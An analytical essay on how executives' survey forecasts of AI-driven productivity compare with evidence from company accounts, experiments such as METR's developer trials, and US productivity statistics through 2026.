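| Output (sum of the two) | +0.7% | +0.5% |

The rise from 1.5% to 1.9% came from executives expecting about the same output from fewer people. The small fall in the expected output gain, from 0.7% to 0.5%, is well within the error that such broad answer bands allow. British firms that answered a follow-up question expected about two thirds of the job reduction to come from hiring fewer new people.

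Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 American employees the same questions. The employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2%. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain, 0.9% compared with 2.3%. Adding the two effects gives an expected rise in output of 1.4% for employees and 1.1% for executives, so the two groups expected roughly similar growth in output.

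Executives are probably a better guide to employment than employees are, since executives decide how many people to hire and employees may not notice an unfilled post. It is less clear which group is the better guide to productivity. Employees see how AI changes their own tasks but may know little about the firm's sales. Executives know the sales figures but used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week on average, and 28% did not use it at work at all.

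### The finance executives' two answers

Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives how AI had changed outcomes including output per worker, revenue, employment, costs and the speed of decisions in 2025, and how it would change them in 2026. Executives chose from seven answers. The researchers counted "little to no change" as zero, a rise of 1 to 5% as 3%, a rise of 5.1 to 10% as 7.5% and any larger rise as 15%.

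The table compares the direct answers on output per worker with the implied gains, for firms with fewer than 500 employees and for larger firms.

| Effect of AI (%) | Small firms, 2025 | Large firms, 2025 | Small firms, 2026 (expected) | Large firms, 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +0.54 | +1.04 | +1.82 | +1.83 |
| Employment | −0.01 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.70 |
| Implied gain (revenue minus employment) | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.74 | 2.53 |
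| Direct answer on output per worker | 1.67 | 2.10 | 2.97 | 3.06 |
| Gap | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.53 |

Across all firms, the gap was 1.2 points in both years. The researchers calculated the implied gain for each firm, which probably explains why their published figures for 2026, 1.62% for small firms and 2.41% for large ones, are slightly lower than those in the table. In the May 2026 version, Baslandze and colleagues call these figures medians, but they must be averages, because weighting them by each group's share of the sample (78% small, 22% large) gives the overall average of 1.8%. In the March version, the median implied gain is zero in both years.

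At least half of the executives perceived no gain in output per worker in 2025, while a tenth perceived a gain of 7.5% or more, so the averages describe few firms. For 2026, the median executive expected a gain of 1 to 5%.

### Is the revenue late?

Baslandze and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to delayed revenue. A sales team might use AI to write twice as many proposals in autumn 2025, but the resulting contracts would bring in revenue in 2026. In the May version, they add that staff spend part of their working time experimenting with AI and learning to use it, which they link to the productivity J-curve. Their main evidence is that the gain perceived for 2025 matches the gain implied for 2026 in all four sectors studied.

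Researchers can test this explanation. If every gain takes a year to reach sales, the implied gain for 2027 should be about 3%, the same as the direct answer for 2026. If the implied gain stays near 2%, a one-year delay can't be the full explanation.

Large firms' answers for 2026 fit the idea that the gap comes from missing revenue. Their gap is half as wide as in 2025, mainly because they expect to employ fewer people. A firm that cuts staff and keeps its sales raises its implied gain immediately, without having to find customers for extra output.

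### Other explanations for the gap

Optimism would also make the direct answers higher than the implied gains. Executives reported the largest effects on things that accounts don't record, and it is easier to be optimistic about these than about costs that the finance department adds up every month. For 2026, they expected the speed and accuracy of decisions to improve by more than 3%, but running costs other than labour to change by between −0.3% and +0.1%. The survey's first published AI results also showed that finance executives did not expect measurable cost savings in 2026 (Richmond Fed, 2025).

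The expected gains also look very large beside what firms planned to spend. The median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. The median firm in the whole sample had revenue of $46 million and 118 employees, or about $390,000 per employee. A 3% gain would be worth about $11,700 in sales per employee, more than 30 times the spending. The comparison is rough because sales are not profit and the two medians come from different groups of firms. Firms may also be leaving out most of the real cost, such as the hours staff spend learning the tools, as they did with earlier IT. But a return this high more likely reflects generous estimates or uncounted costs than the effect of AI subscriptions alone.

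The gap could arise without any optimism if executives have a broader idea of productivity. Baslandze and colleagues suggest that executives may be thinking of smoother workflows, faster tasks and greater capacity, as well as revenue per worker. If an accounts department of ten people used AI to prepare the monthly figures in six days instead of eight, its finance director could fairly call the department more productive. But the company's sales would be the same, and so would its sales per employee, unless the department lost a post or took on other useful work. In this case the gap would never close, because no extra revenue would follow.

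Rework can also reduce time savings before they raise output. In a survey by Workday, which sells software to finance and personnel departments, employees lost more than a third of the time AI had saved them to redoing the work (cited in CFO Brew, 2026). At that rate, an executive who counted five hours saved a week would overstate the net saving, which would be less than three hours and twenty minutes.

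Part of the gap may come from the answer bands. Suppose AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.8% and lets it employ 0.6% fewer people. Output per worker rises by about 1.4%, so the finance director ticks the band for a 1 to 5% rise, which the researchers count as 3%. The changes in revenue and employment are each below 1%, so the director ticks "little to no change" for both, and the implied gain is zero. The director answers every question accurately, but the data show a gap of three points. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar gap when they used the top and bottom of each band instead of the middle, but that test would not have removed this problem if "little to no change" still counted as zero.

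These explanations can all be true at once, and one round of answers can't separate them. A panel survey can do better because it questions the same finance executives repeatedly. If the gains are delayed, revenue should rise roughly as the executives forecast. If the executives are too optimistic, revenue should fall short of their forecasts. If they define productivity more broadly, the revenue forecasts may come true while the gap persists year after year.

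### Where executives expect the gains to come from

Finance executives rated their reasons for investing in AI from 0 (not important) to 4 (extremely important). More efficient production came first with 2.9, followed by labour productivity and better decisions with 2.7 each. Reducing labour costs scored 2.0.

The largest implied gains were associated with motives other than the most important ones. Baslandze and colleagues compared firms within the same broad sector and found that those investing mainly to develop products had implied gains 0.8 points higher in 2025 and 1.2 points higher in 2026. The figures were similar for firms that wanted to reach or serve customers better. Wanting to cut labour costs had no clear link with the implied gain. Differences in motive explain little of the variation between firms, and executives who are enthusiastic about new products may also overestimate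 the revenue they will bring.

If the executives are right, AI's gains will come mainly from new sales. In Bower's study of capital projects, managers were much worse at forecasting profit from new products than cost savings.

### Two surveys of American executives

The two surveys' results for the United States differ widely, although researchers collected the responses in overlapping weeks and the Atlanta Fed took part in both. The finance executives perceived a gain of 1.8% in 2025 alone, while American executives in the four-country survey perceived less than 0.3% over three years. The finance executives expected 3.0% in 2026, and the other group expected 2.3% by the end of 2028. Baslandze and colleagues write that the two surveys generally support each other because both found small past changes and moderate expected ones. The surveys agree on direction, but their estimates of past gains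 differ by a factor of six or more.

Most of the difference comes from how many executives reported any gain. Only 9% of the American answers in the four-country survey reported an effect on productivity, whereas at least a quarter of the finance executives put their gain in 2025 at 3% or more. The wording probably matters, because the four-country question was about sales per employee, while the finance executives' question was about output per worker, which can more easily include improvements that customers have not yet paid for. The implied gain of 0.6%, which is based on revenue like the four-country question, is much closer to the four-country figure.

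The finance executives also answered a long list of questions about possible improvements. An executive who has just reported faster decisions may feel that output per worker must have risen too. The four-country survey covered only two effects, employment and productivity. Neither research team tested whether the longer list changed the answers, which they could do by giving half of a panel the shorter one.

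The annual figures can also be read in two ways. Baslandze and colleagues usually describe them as growth in productivity during the year, but in explaining one result they say that large firms expect output per worker in 2026 to be 3.06% higher than it would otherwise have been. If executives answered in the first sense, the gains for 2025 and 2026 add up to 4.8%. If they answered in the second, the 3.0% for 2026 already includes the 1.8% for 2025, and AI adds only 1.2 points in 2026. The executives may not all have answered in the same sense.

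### Later waves and the first forecasts

Finance executives answered further questions about AI in the first quarter of 2026, and the Richmond Fed (2026) described the results as "a continuation of trends". Firms were still increasing their investment and expecting gains in labour productivity, though executives' use of AI was growing more slowly in some places. In May 2026, two thirds of 313 Texas executives told the Dallas Fed that their firms used AI (*Special Questions*, 2026), up from 59% a year earlier but unchanged since December 2025.

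Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the four-country survey between May and July 2026 and to add Canada, Mexico, South Africa and South Korea, according to their June 2026 slides. Responses from the new countries will show whether expectations there are closer to the American or the German ones. Adding these countries will change the average, so comparisons over time should use only the original four.

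No three-year forecast has reached its end date yet. The oldest are from British executives, who between February and April 2025 expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5% by early 2028. In the Bank of England's report of November 2026, firms in the same panel put the gain over the previous three years at about 0.5%. Even if all of that gain had come since early 2025, it would be a third of the expected gain after more than half of the forecast period. Some of it must have come earlier, because by the end of 2025 executives were already reporting a small gain for a period that began in 2022.

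Gains have been slow so far, but the forecast could still prove right because executives may have expected most of the gain in the final year. Some firms that answered in 2026 may also not have answered in 2025.

The finance executives' forecast covers only 2026, which ends this month. The researchers can ask the same executives the same questions again and compare the expected 3.0% with the perceived gain and the expected 1.8% with the implied gain. This test will be more useful with executives who have forgotten their earlier answers.

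### How the question and sample change the headline

Yotzov and colleagues note in a slide that a survey's result depends on the wording of the question, the date, the choice of firms and the job of the person who replies. Estimates of how many firms use AI illustrate all four.

| Source | Period | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | February 2024 | 5% of businesses |
| US Census Bureau | December 2025 | 18% of businesses |
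| Institute of Directors, UK | 2025 | 49% of businesses |
| Four-country survey, United States | November 2025 | 78% of firms, weighted by employment |
| McKinsey | 2025 | 88% of organisations |

A productivity figure for "firms that use AI" covers very different groups of firms depending on the survey. McKinsey counts an organisation as using AI if at least one business function uses it, so a single marketing team is enough. The Census Bureau counts each business once, however small, and the person who fills in its form is often not an executive. Weighting by employment would raise its figure, as it did from 5% to 9% in February 2024. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies that included robotics and machine learning, which may have reminded some of them of systems they would not otherwise have called AI.

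Surveys that count the respondents who expect a gain produce larger numbers than surveys that estimate the gain. In a January 2026 survey by the National Association for Business Economics, 73% of respondents thought that AI would raise their company's productivity that year, and 48% of the companies were using AI in pilot projects. The 73% includes everyone who expected a gain, whether of 0.5% or 10%. In the four-country survey, however, 60% of executives expected no effect over three years.

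Headlines can also attach a number to the wrong claim. The headline of WICPA's *Survey* (2026) gives 56% as the share of economists who expect AI to boost productivity and sales. In the article, 56% is the share who expected higher sales in the next three months for any reason, and the figure for AI is 73%. *45% of CFOs Say Their AI Investments Lean Toward Productivity* (O'Bannon, 2026) gives 45% as a share of finance chiefs in its title but as a share of AI investments in its summary. These are different quantities, because one company can make many investments, and neither measures results.

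A sponsor's business can influence the questions in its survey, as with the consultancies' surveys of ERP and the cloud. A software company that sells AI tools has a reason to ask about time saved. Workday's finding about wasted time is unflattering to AI but could still help a company that sells a more reliable product.

### Aims and achievements

If one survey found that 84% of executives rank productivity first among their aims for AI, and another found that 3% of firms have met their AI goals, the two findings would not conflict. They also would not show that AI has failed to deliver the productivity gains executives wanted.

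The 84% figure measures executives' priorities, not the size of the gains they expect. An executive can rank productivity first before the firm has bought anything. The 3% figure does measure results, but it depends heavily on what counts as meeting a goal. If each firm set five goals and had an even chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, only about 3% of firms (0.5⁵) would meet all five, even though half would meet their productivity goal.

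The date of the survey also affects the results, because a firm one year into a three-year plan has not met its goals even if it is on schedule, and a firm still running pilots may not have set any. Neither figure measures how large the gains were. A firm that aimed to raise productivity by 10% and managed 6% would be among the 97% that fell short, while a firm that aimed for 1% and got it would be among the 3%.

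## What has been measured of AI's effect on firms so far

Researchers can measure AI's effect from company accounts, government records and experiments, without relying on executives' estimates. These studies mostly cover firms other than those that made the forecasts, so they can show whether executives' forecasts are plausible but not whether any particular forecast was right. Some of the most detailed data also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

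### American factories before chatbots

The US Census Bureau surveyed about 28,500 factories in 2021 on whether they used AI for tasks such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. Only 22.8% did, according to *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), the same team linked the answers to the bureau's records of each factory's output, workers and equipment. They also used a second set of records, covering about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, to follow individual firms over time.

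The early effect was negative. The researchers combined each factory's answers into an index of AI use, and an increase of one standard deviation in the index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. When they used an instrumental variable to account for firms choosing whether to adopt AI, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They don't regard 44% as typical, because it applies to businesses whose decision to adopt depended on whether they had staff with AI skills, and not to digitally advanced firms that would have adopted AI anyway.

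The early fall resembles the productivity J-curve, but McElheran and colleagues argue that the loss was mainly real, not caused by gaps in the factories' accounts. Factories that adopted AI built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and shed workers. Older factories lost the most, and about half of their loss came from giving up management routines that had worked well, such as regular reviews of performance figures.

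Firms that adopted AI early and survived went on to grow faster. Among younger factories, an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, the same increase was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which manufacturing as a whole lost 1.5% of its jobs. These figures exclude firms that closed, so they overstate the growth that a firm about to adopt AI can expect.

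The researchers also estimated that factories without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if their firm used AI elsewhere. Knowledge may spread within a firm, but 40% is a very large effect for a technology the factory doesn't use. The difference may instead reflect good management across a firm's factories.

The records end in 2022 and don't give the year each factory adopted AI. They show a loss followed by growth, but not how long an executive should expect the loss to last.

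### European firms

In *How AI is affecting productivity and jobs in Europe* (2026), Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues matched survey answers from more than 12,000 European firms to company accounts. They estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, with no fall in employment in the short run. They used the rate of AI adoption among similar American firms as their instrument, since a European firm can't influence it.

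Even so, an industry with many American adopters may have been growing for other reasons on both continents.

The European and American results don't directly contradict each other. One measures labour productivity and the other TFP, so new equipment bought along with AI could explain part of the difference. The American data also cover only manufacturing, where changing one step of production can disrupt the others.

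### Listed companies before and after ChatGPT

The most recent accounts are in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, a set of slides from June 2026 by Rice and Guerrini (2026) of the Central Bank of Ireland and the European Central Bank. They used quarterly accounts for 13,331 listed companies around the world from 2010 to the end of 2025. To find out which companies used AI, they had a language model search transcripts of 340,361 earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors. It looked for statements that the company was using or investing in AI, and agreed with the researchers' own reading on 87% of 500 test sentences.

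A company counted as an adopter once it made such statements in two consecutive quarters. Rice and Guerrini paired 1,296 adopters with similar companies in the same sector that never qualified. They compared the two companies' growth in each pair, separately for before and after ChatGPT's release. The table gives the adopters' extra growth in percentage points a year, with standard errors in brackets.

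| Outcome | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | −0.34 (0.42) | −0.69 (0.30) |
| Revenue | −1.75 (0.70) | +0.73 (0.84) |
| Revenue per employee | −1.44 (0.64) | +1.59 (0.87) |

Adopters' revenue per employee grew more slowly than that of similar companies before ChatGPT, and about 1.6 points a year faster afterwards. If that estimate is right, adopters would gain nearly 5% over three years, well above the 0.29% that executives in the four-country survey perceived across all firms.

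However, the estimate's standard error means that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 3.3 points. Nearly half of the gain comes from slower employment growth, and the rest comes from an increase in revenue that isn't statistically significant.

The method also counts a company that sells an AI product as an adopter, just like one that uses AI in its accounts department. At the end of 2025, only about 20% of the calls that mentioned AI use were purely about internal uses. Part of the gain after 2022 could therefore be revenue from selling AI during a boom. Over the whole period, the results changed noticeably when Rice and Guerrini left out American technology companies.

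Other work on listed companies finds no clear gain. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that large American companies with deeper AI adoption didn't consistently have higher revenue per employee from 2016 to 2025. Outside the technology sector, the companies with the least productive staff may be the most eager to adopt AI, which would hide a gain. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker had been flat at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. He concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector, according to Peck (2026) in *Companies still don't quite know what to do with AI*. His data don't establish this, because they don't show what revenue per worker would have been without AI.

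Whether productivity appears to rise with AI use also depends on how it is measured. *From Clerks to Agentic-AI* (2026) compares financial firms with themselves over time. As firms wrote more about AI in their official filings, their revenue per employee fell, while the assets they managed per employee rose. For example, if a fund manager's employees each manage $100 million at a 1% fee, revenue per employee is $1 million. If AI lets each of them manage $150 million, but competition cuts the fee to 0.6%, revenue per employee falls to $900,000. An executive who had forecast higher productivity would be right if they meant assets per employee but wrong if they meant revenue per employee. The study reports only associations, so it doesn't show whether AI caused either change.

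### Danish pay and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in late 2024 and linked their answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect most, such as software developers, accountants and customer support staff. They compared how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who used chatbots and those who didn't.

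One study found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired neither more nor fewer people than others.

Workers did report saving time. At workplaces that encouraged chatbots, paid for them and trained staff, 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Across all users, 85% said they spent the time saved on other tasks. The productivity gain depends on whether those tasks were worth as much as the original work, which the study couldn't measure because its data on firms' revenue ended in 2022.

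The Danish result therefore supports executives who say that AI has hardly changed employment, but it does not test their productivity estimates, because a firm could produce more with the same staff and keep all of the gain as profit. Even if the whole 0.29% gain that executives perceived had gone into pay, it would have been too small to detect in a study that can rule out only effects above 2%.

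### Do optimistic managers run more productive firms?

Mark Ma of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues have compared managers' and employees' attitudes to AI with company results. They used millions of employee reviews from the website Glassdoor, company accounts, and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years. Their wider project covers more than 3,200 firms and also uses earnings calls.

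In a June 2026 Miami Herald interview, *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, Ma said that employees' attitudes were related to productivity and managers' were not. Managers were "very optimistic" about AI, while employees were much gloomier about AI than about their employers in general, mainly because they feared for their jobs. Ma concluded that this fear was lowering productivity and cancelling out AI's benefits.

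This is the closest existing test of whether executives' optimism about AI identifies the firms that gain most. The results suggest that optimism doesn't identify them, but the test is weaker than it looks for two reasons.

The first is timing. About 95% of what companies said about AI and productivity on earnings calls from 2000 to 2025 concerned future gains, compared with about 75% of what they said about productivity in other contexts, according to CIO Dive's summary of the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity*. Comparing a manager's optimism about 2028 with today's accounts tests it too early. The second is that managers have good reasons to sound confident in front of investors. If nearly all of them do, the attitudes they express differ too little to separate good firms from bad ones, whatever they privately expect.

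Low productivity may also make employees gloomy, rather than the reverse. A company that is losing customers becomes less productive and cuts staff, which frightens the remaining employees, and their reviews get worse. AI might have little to do with either the lower productivity or the worse reviews.

Ma and colleagues also found that companies announced more AI-related layoffs as they announced more AI investments. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma argues that managers cut jobs to show investors a quick return, and that some did so before spending the money on AI. On average, share prices hardly moved after the layoff announcements, which suggests that investors did not expect the cuts to make these companies much more valuable, although they may have anticipated some of the cuts.

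### Experiments on single tasks

Experiments avoid most of these problems because researchers assign access to AI at random. In the best-known experiments, summarised by Rice and Guerrini, customer support staff with an AI assistant were 15% more productive, people doing writing tasks with AI finished 40% faster and produced better work, and software developers with AI completed 26% more tasks.

Gains of this size shrink when averaged over a whole firm. Suppose that a fifth of a company's staff are developers who spend 30% of their time writing code, and that AI lets them write 26% more code an hour. They can write the same code in 1 ÷ 1.26 = 79% of the time, a saving of 21%. That saves the company 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.21 = 1.3% of its working time, which is a gain only if the developers use the time well. Peck quotes a workplace consultant who says that AI has made it faster to write code but not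 to decide what to do with it.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that bears most directly on forecasts. The researchers work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

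The developers' forecast was wrong by 24 + 19 = 43 points. What they later perceived differed from their forecast by 4 points and from what happened by the other 39. A survey that compared only their forecast with their later perception would have made the forecast look very accurate.

The trial's participants were developers judging their own work over a few hours, which should be easier than an executive's task of judging a whole company's work over three years. But executives can consult budgets, sales figures and several departments, and the mistakes of different employees may partly cancel out. The trial shows that people can be badly wrong about AI's effect on work they know well, but it can't show that executives are wrong by a similar amount.

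The 19% slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the first results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers were about 4% faster, though neither result is statistically significant. The true gain was probably larger, because many developers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and these were likely the tasks where it helped most. METR decided to change the experiment's design for this reason.

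The returning developers' new result is close to what they and their colleagues forecast in 2025, but that doesn't make the forecast right, because it was about the tools available at the time. Similarly, an executive who expected a large gain from AI in 2025 and got it a year or two later from a better product would have been right that AI could deliver the gain but wrong about when.

### National productivity in 2026

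American productivity grew quickly in 2026, but how quickly depends on the estimate. The table gives two official estimates of output per hour for the third quarter. Annualised growth is how much output per hour would grow in a year if the quarter's rate continued.

| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | First estimate, November | Revised, December |
|---|---|---|
| Business outside farming, annualised | +3.6% | +4.9% |
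| Business outside farming, compared with a year earlier | +2.1% | +2.4% |
| Manufacturing, annualised | +0.3% | −0.5% |

Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports the first estimate of the annualised rate, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the rise from a year earlier. The bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, revised the annualised rate to 4.9%, the highest quarterly figure since 2020. At that rate, output per hour rose by about 1.2% in three months. One month's revision changed the annualised rate by 1.3 points, so a single quarter is weak evidence of AI's effect on productivity.

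Longer averages of productivity growth are steadier. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is 0.8 points faster than the 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and close to the 2.2% average since 1947.

Economists disagree about what caused the improvement. Much of it predates ChatGPT, and Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board attribute it mainly to older causes. Ma's article in Fortune cites evidence for two other causes, remote work and staff cuts in sectors such as technology. Remote work spread in 2020, so it fits the early years better than AI does. It fits 2026 less well, since a one-time change should raise productivity but not keep it growing faster indefinitely.

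Staff cuts can't explain the latest quarter's economy-wide productivity growth. Total hours worked were unchanged, so all the growth came from higher output. Since 2019, hours have risen by 0.4% a year. Cuts at technology companies may have raised productivity there, but other employers must have added more hours than those companies removed.

Executives' survey answers leave unclear how much of the improvement is due to AI. American executives in the four-country survey perceived a gain from AI of less than 0.3% over three years. That is about 0.1 points a year, which would be about an eighth of the improvement. The finance executives' answers about revenue and employment imply a gain of 0.6% in 2025 alone. If every firm had gained as much, AI would account for three quarters of that year's improvement.

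AI's effect may also differ between the firms that make it and the firms that use it. Baslandze and colleagues point out that technology companies that build data centres make much of the investment in AI, while ordinary firms rent the results. Robert Gordon made a similar point about computer makers in 1999. Slok's figures, which show flat revenue per worker outside the largest technology firms, would fit the same pattern in the 2020s. Manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, so the growth came from other sectors.

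The Danish study found that pay had not risen with AI use, but flat pay is weak evidence about productivity because output per hour can grow faster than pay. That has evidently happened in the United States, where workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

### Which forecasts have reached their date

Almost none of the forecasts that executives have made about AI can be compared with a measured result yet.

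| Forecast | Period it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in METR's first trial: tasks take 24% less time | Early 2025 | Wrong: tasks took 19% longer |
| Finance executives: output per worker up 3.0% | 2026 | Their own verdict possible in early 2027, accounts later that year |
| British executives in early 2025: sales per employee up 1.5% | To early 2028 | More than a year to run |
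| Finance executives: share of staff in routine clerical work down by more than 2 points | To 2028 | More than a year to run |
| Executives in four countries: sales per employee up 1.4% | To the winter of 2028–29 | About two years to run |

The executives' forecast for clerical work may be their easiest to check. A firm can count its clerks at the start and end of the forecast period, much as firms in the 1960s could count the clerks whose jobs a computer would replace. It would still have to decide how many of the lost jobs were due to AI, but it wouldn't need anyone's opinion of how productive the remaining staff had become.

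The finance executives' productivity forecast for 2026 will be harder to check. The researchers can match respondents to published accounts only for listed companies, and most of the companies are small. For most of the unlisted ones, they will depend on the revenue and employment figures that the executives report. Those figures would give each firm's actual growth in sales per employee. To estimate how much of that growth came from AI, the researchers would need to compare firms that spent heavily on AI with similar firms that spent little.

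Even a good comparison of the survey's 734 firms would probably be too imprecise to distinguish an accurate forecast from one that was double the actual gain. Rice and Guerrini had 1,296 pairs of companies, and their margin of error was about 1.7 points a year in either direction, nearly as large as the finance executives' implied forecast of a 1.8% gain for 2026.

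## Turning an AI survey figure into a forecast

Executives in four countries expected AI to raise sales per employee by 1.4% by the winter of 2028–29. Anyone who needs a forecast before the accounts for that period come out, such as a finance ministry estimating tax revenue, has to adjust the survey figure. Each adjustment needs an assumption, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and recalculate the forecast.

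### The yearly rate

A gain of 1.4% over three years works out to about 0.46% a year (1.014^(1/3) − 1). This is in addition to whatever growth a firm would have had without AI. Suppose sales per employee are £200,000 and would otherwise grow by 1.5% a year. After three years they would reach about £209,100 without AI and £212,100 with it.

The yearly rate helps in comparing forecasts that cover different periods. Yotzov and colleagues cite three estimates by economists. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise American TFP by at most 0.66% over ten years. Florian Misch and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund put the gain in European TFP at about 1.1% over five years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 points a year to American labour productivity for a decade.

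The TFP estimates first need to be converted into growth in output per worker. If firms add capital until the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level, capital per worker grows at the same rate, g, as output per worker. The production function then gives g = a + αg, where a is TFP growth, so g = a ÷ (1 − α). With α at 0.3, Acemoglu's upper limit becomes about 0.09% a year and the European estimate about 0.31%. The executives' 0.46% is about five times the first figure and less than a third of Goldman Sachs's, so it is moderate by the standards of economists, whose forecasts vary widely.

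### The answer bands

The 1.4% figure depends on the values researchers gave to "small" and "large" effects. The table shows the result with two other sets of values. The calculation assumes that the roughly 3% of firms outside the three main answers all expect a small fall.

| Answer | Share of firms | Published values | Lower values | Higher values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rise (more than 5%) | 12% | 7.5% | 6% | 10% |
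| Small rise (less than 5%) | 25% | 2.5% | 1% | 4% |
| No effect | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fall | 3% | −2.5% | −1% | −4% |
| Average | | 1.45% | 0.94% | 2.08% |

The answers are the same in all three columns, but the highest average is more than twice the lowest. Sampling error matters much less. With the published values, the answers have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the average of 6,000 answers has a standard error of about 0.03. Even if weighting by employment made the sample only as informative as 1,500 equally weighted answers, the margin of error would be about ±0.13 points.

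Even the higher values may be too low, because the top band has no upper limit and a few firms may expect very large gains. If 2% of all firms expected a 30% gain and the other firms in the top band expected 7.5%, the average would be 1.9%. Spending on AI is similarly uneven. According to the Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the average was $3,108 before researchers capped the most extreme answers. But heavy spending doesn't prove that a firm expects a large gain in sales per employee, since some of the biggest spenders build AI for other companies.

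### Perceived and implied gains

The 1.4% is a stated expectation. Even if executives later report a gain of that size, their own figures for sales and employment may show a smaller one. A survey of American finance executives by Baslandze and colleagues gives a rough idea of the difference. The gain implied by the executives' answers on revenue and employment was a third of their direct estimate for 2025 and three fifths of it for 2026. Applying those ratios to 1.4% gives about 0.5% and 0.8%.

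The ratio nearly doubled between two years on the same questionnaire, and it varied by firm size, from 0.33 for small firms in 2025 to 0.83 for large firms in 2026. The gap was steadier, at 1.2 percentage points in both years, but subtracting 1.2 points a year from a gain of 0.46% a year would turn the forecast into a loss.

The ratio should also depend on the length of the period if the gap exists because revenue comes late. Suppose AI raises what a firm can produce by the same amount in each of three years, and customers pay for each year's gain one year later. By the end of the third year, sales reflect two thirds of the gain. If half of the gain instead comes in the final year, sales reflect only half.

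However, the four-country question was already about sales per employee. An executive who answered it carefully would have left out faster paperwork that brings in no sales and allowed for revenue that arrives late. Reducing the answer again would then correct for the same problems twice. A reasonable range for the ratio is therefore 0.6 to 1, and the midpoint of 0.8 reduces the expected gain from 1.45% to about 1.2%.

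### Correcting for overestimation

It would be a mistake to multiply the average by 0.49, the slope that Yotzov and colleagues found when they compared firms' sales forecasts with results. The slope describes how much the differences between firms shrink from forecast to result. Random errors in the forecasts cancel out in the average, so they are no reason to reduce it.

The next table shows this by applying the slope of 0.49 to AI and assuming that the average forecast of 1.45% is right. The calibration line then passes through the point where both forecast and result are 1.45%, so its intercept is 1.45 × (1 − 0.49) = 0.74.

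| Gain the executive expects | Share of firms | Gain the line predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 12% | 4.4% |
| 2.5% | 25% | 2.0% |
| 0% | 60% | 0.7% |
| −2.5% | 3% | −0.5% |
| Average: 1.45% | | 1.45% |

The most optimistic firms gain less than they expected, but firms that expected no gain get 0.7%, and the average doesn't change. A firm whose executive expects a 7.5% gain should therefore plan for less, but a finance ministry has no reason to halve the national figure. The average needs correcting only for bias, meaning errors that most executives make in the same direction.

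The size of the bias varies widely in the earlier evidence. The panels' sales forecasts were nearly right on average, but new products at the company Bower studied delivered 10% of the forecast. McKinsey's respondents reported that digital transformations delivered 25% to 31% of the forecast.

Cloud computing is the fairest comparison with AI among the earlier waves. Firms rent both, can start small and stop paying if the results disappoint. The median small firm in the finance executives' survey expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and about 65% of small firms' AI spending goes on subscriptions, services and training. A typical ERP installation was a multi-million-dollar project, so managers had stronger reasons to exaggerate its benefits and fewer chances to change course. Factory robots and the chemical plants in RAND's study were also large, fixed investments.

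We can use Accenture's surveys to estimate roughly what share of the expected cloud benefits companies received, which the surveys didn't report. In 2020, 37% of respondents had fully achieved what they expected, 46% had mostly achieved it and 17% had done worse. If we guess that "mostly" means three quarters of the benefit and "worse" means one quarter, the average share is 0.37 + 0.46 × 0.75 + 0.17 × 0.25 ≈ 0.76. The same calculation for 2022 gives about 0.8.

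AI changes the work of people throughout a firm, whereas the cloud mostly replaced machines that IT staff looked after. Digital transformations also faced the difficulty of changing people's work, which makes McKinsey's figures a sensible pessimistic case. But those figures describe ambitious programmes, and the executives in the four-country survey expected much smaller gains and had no budget to win by exaggerating.

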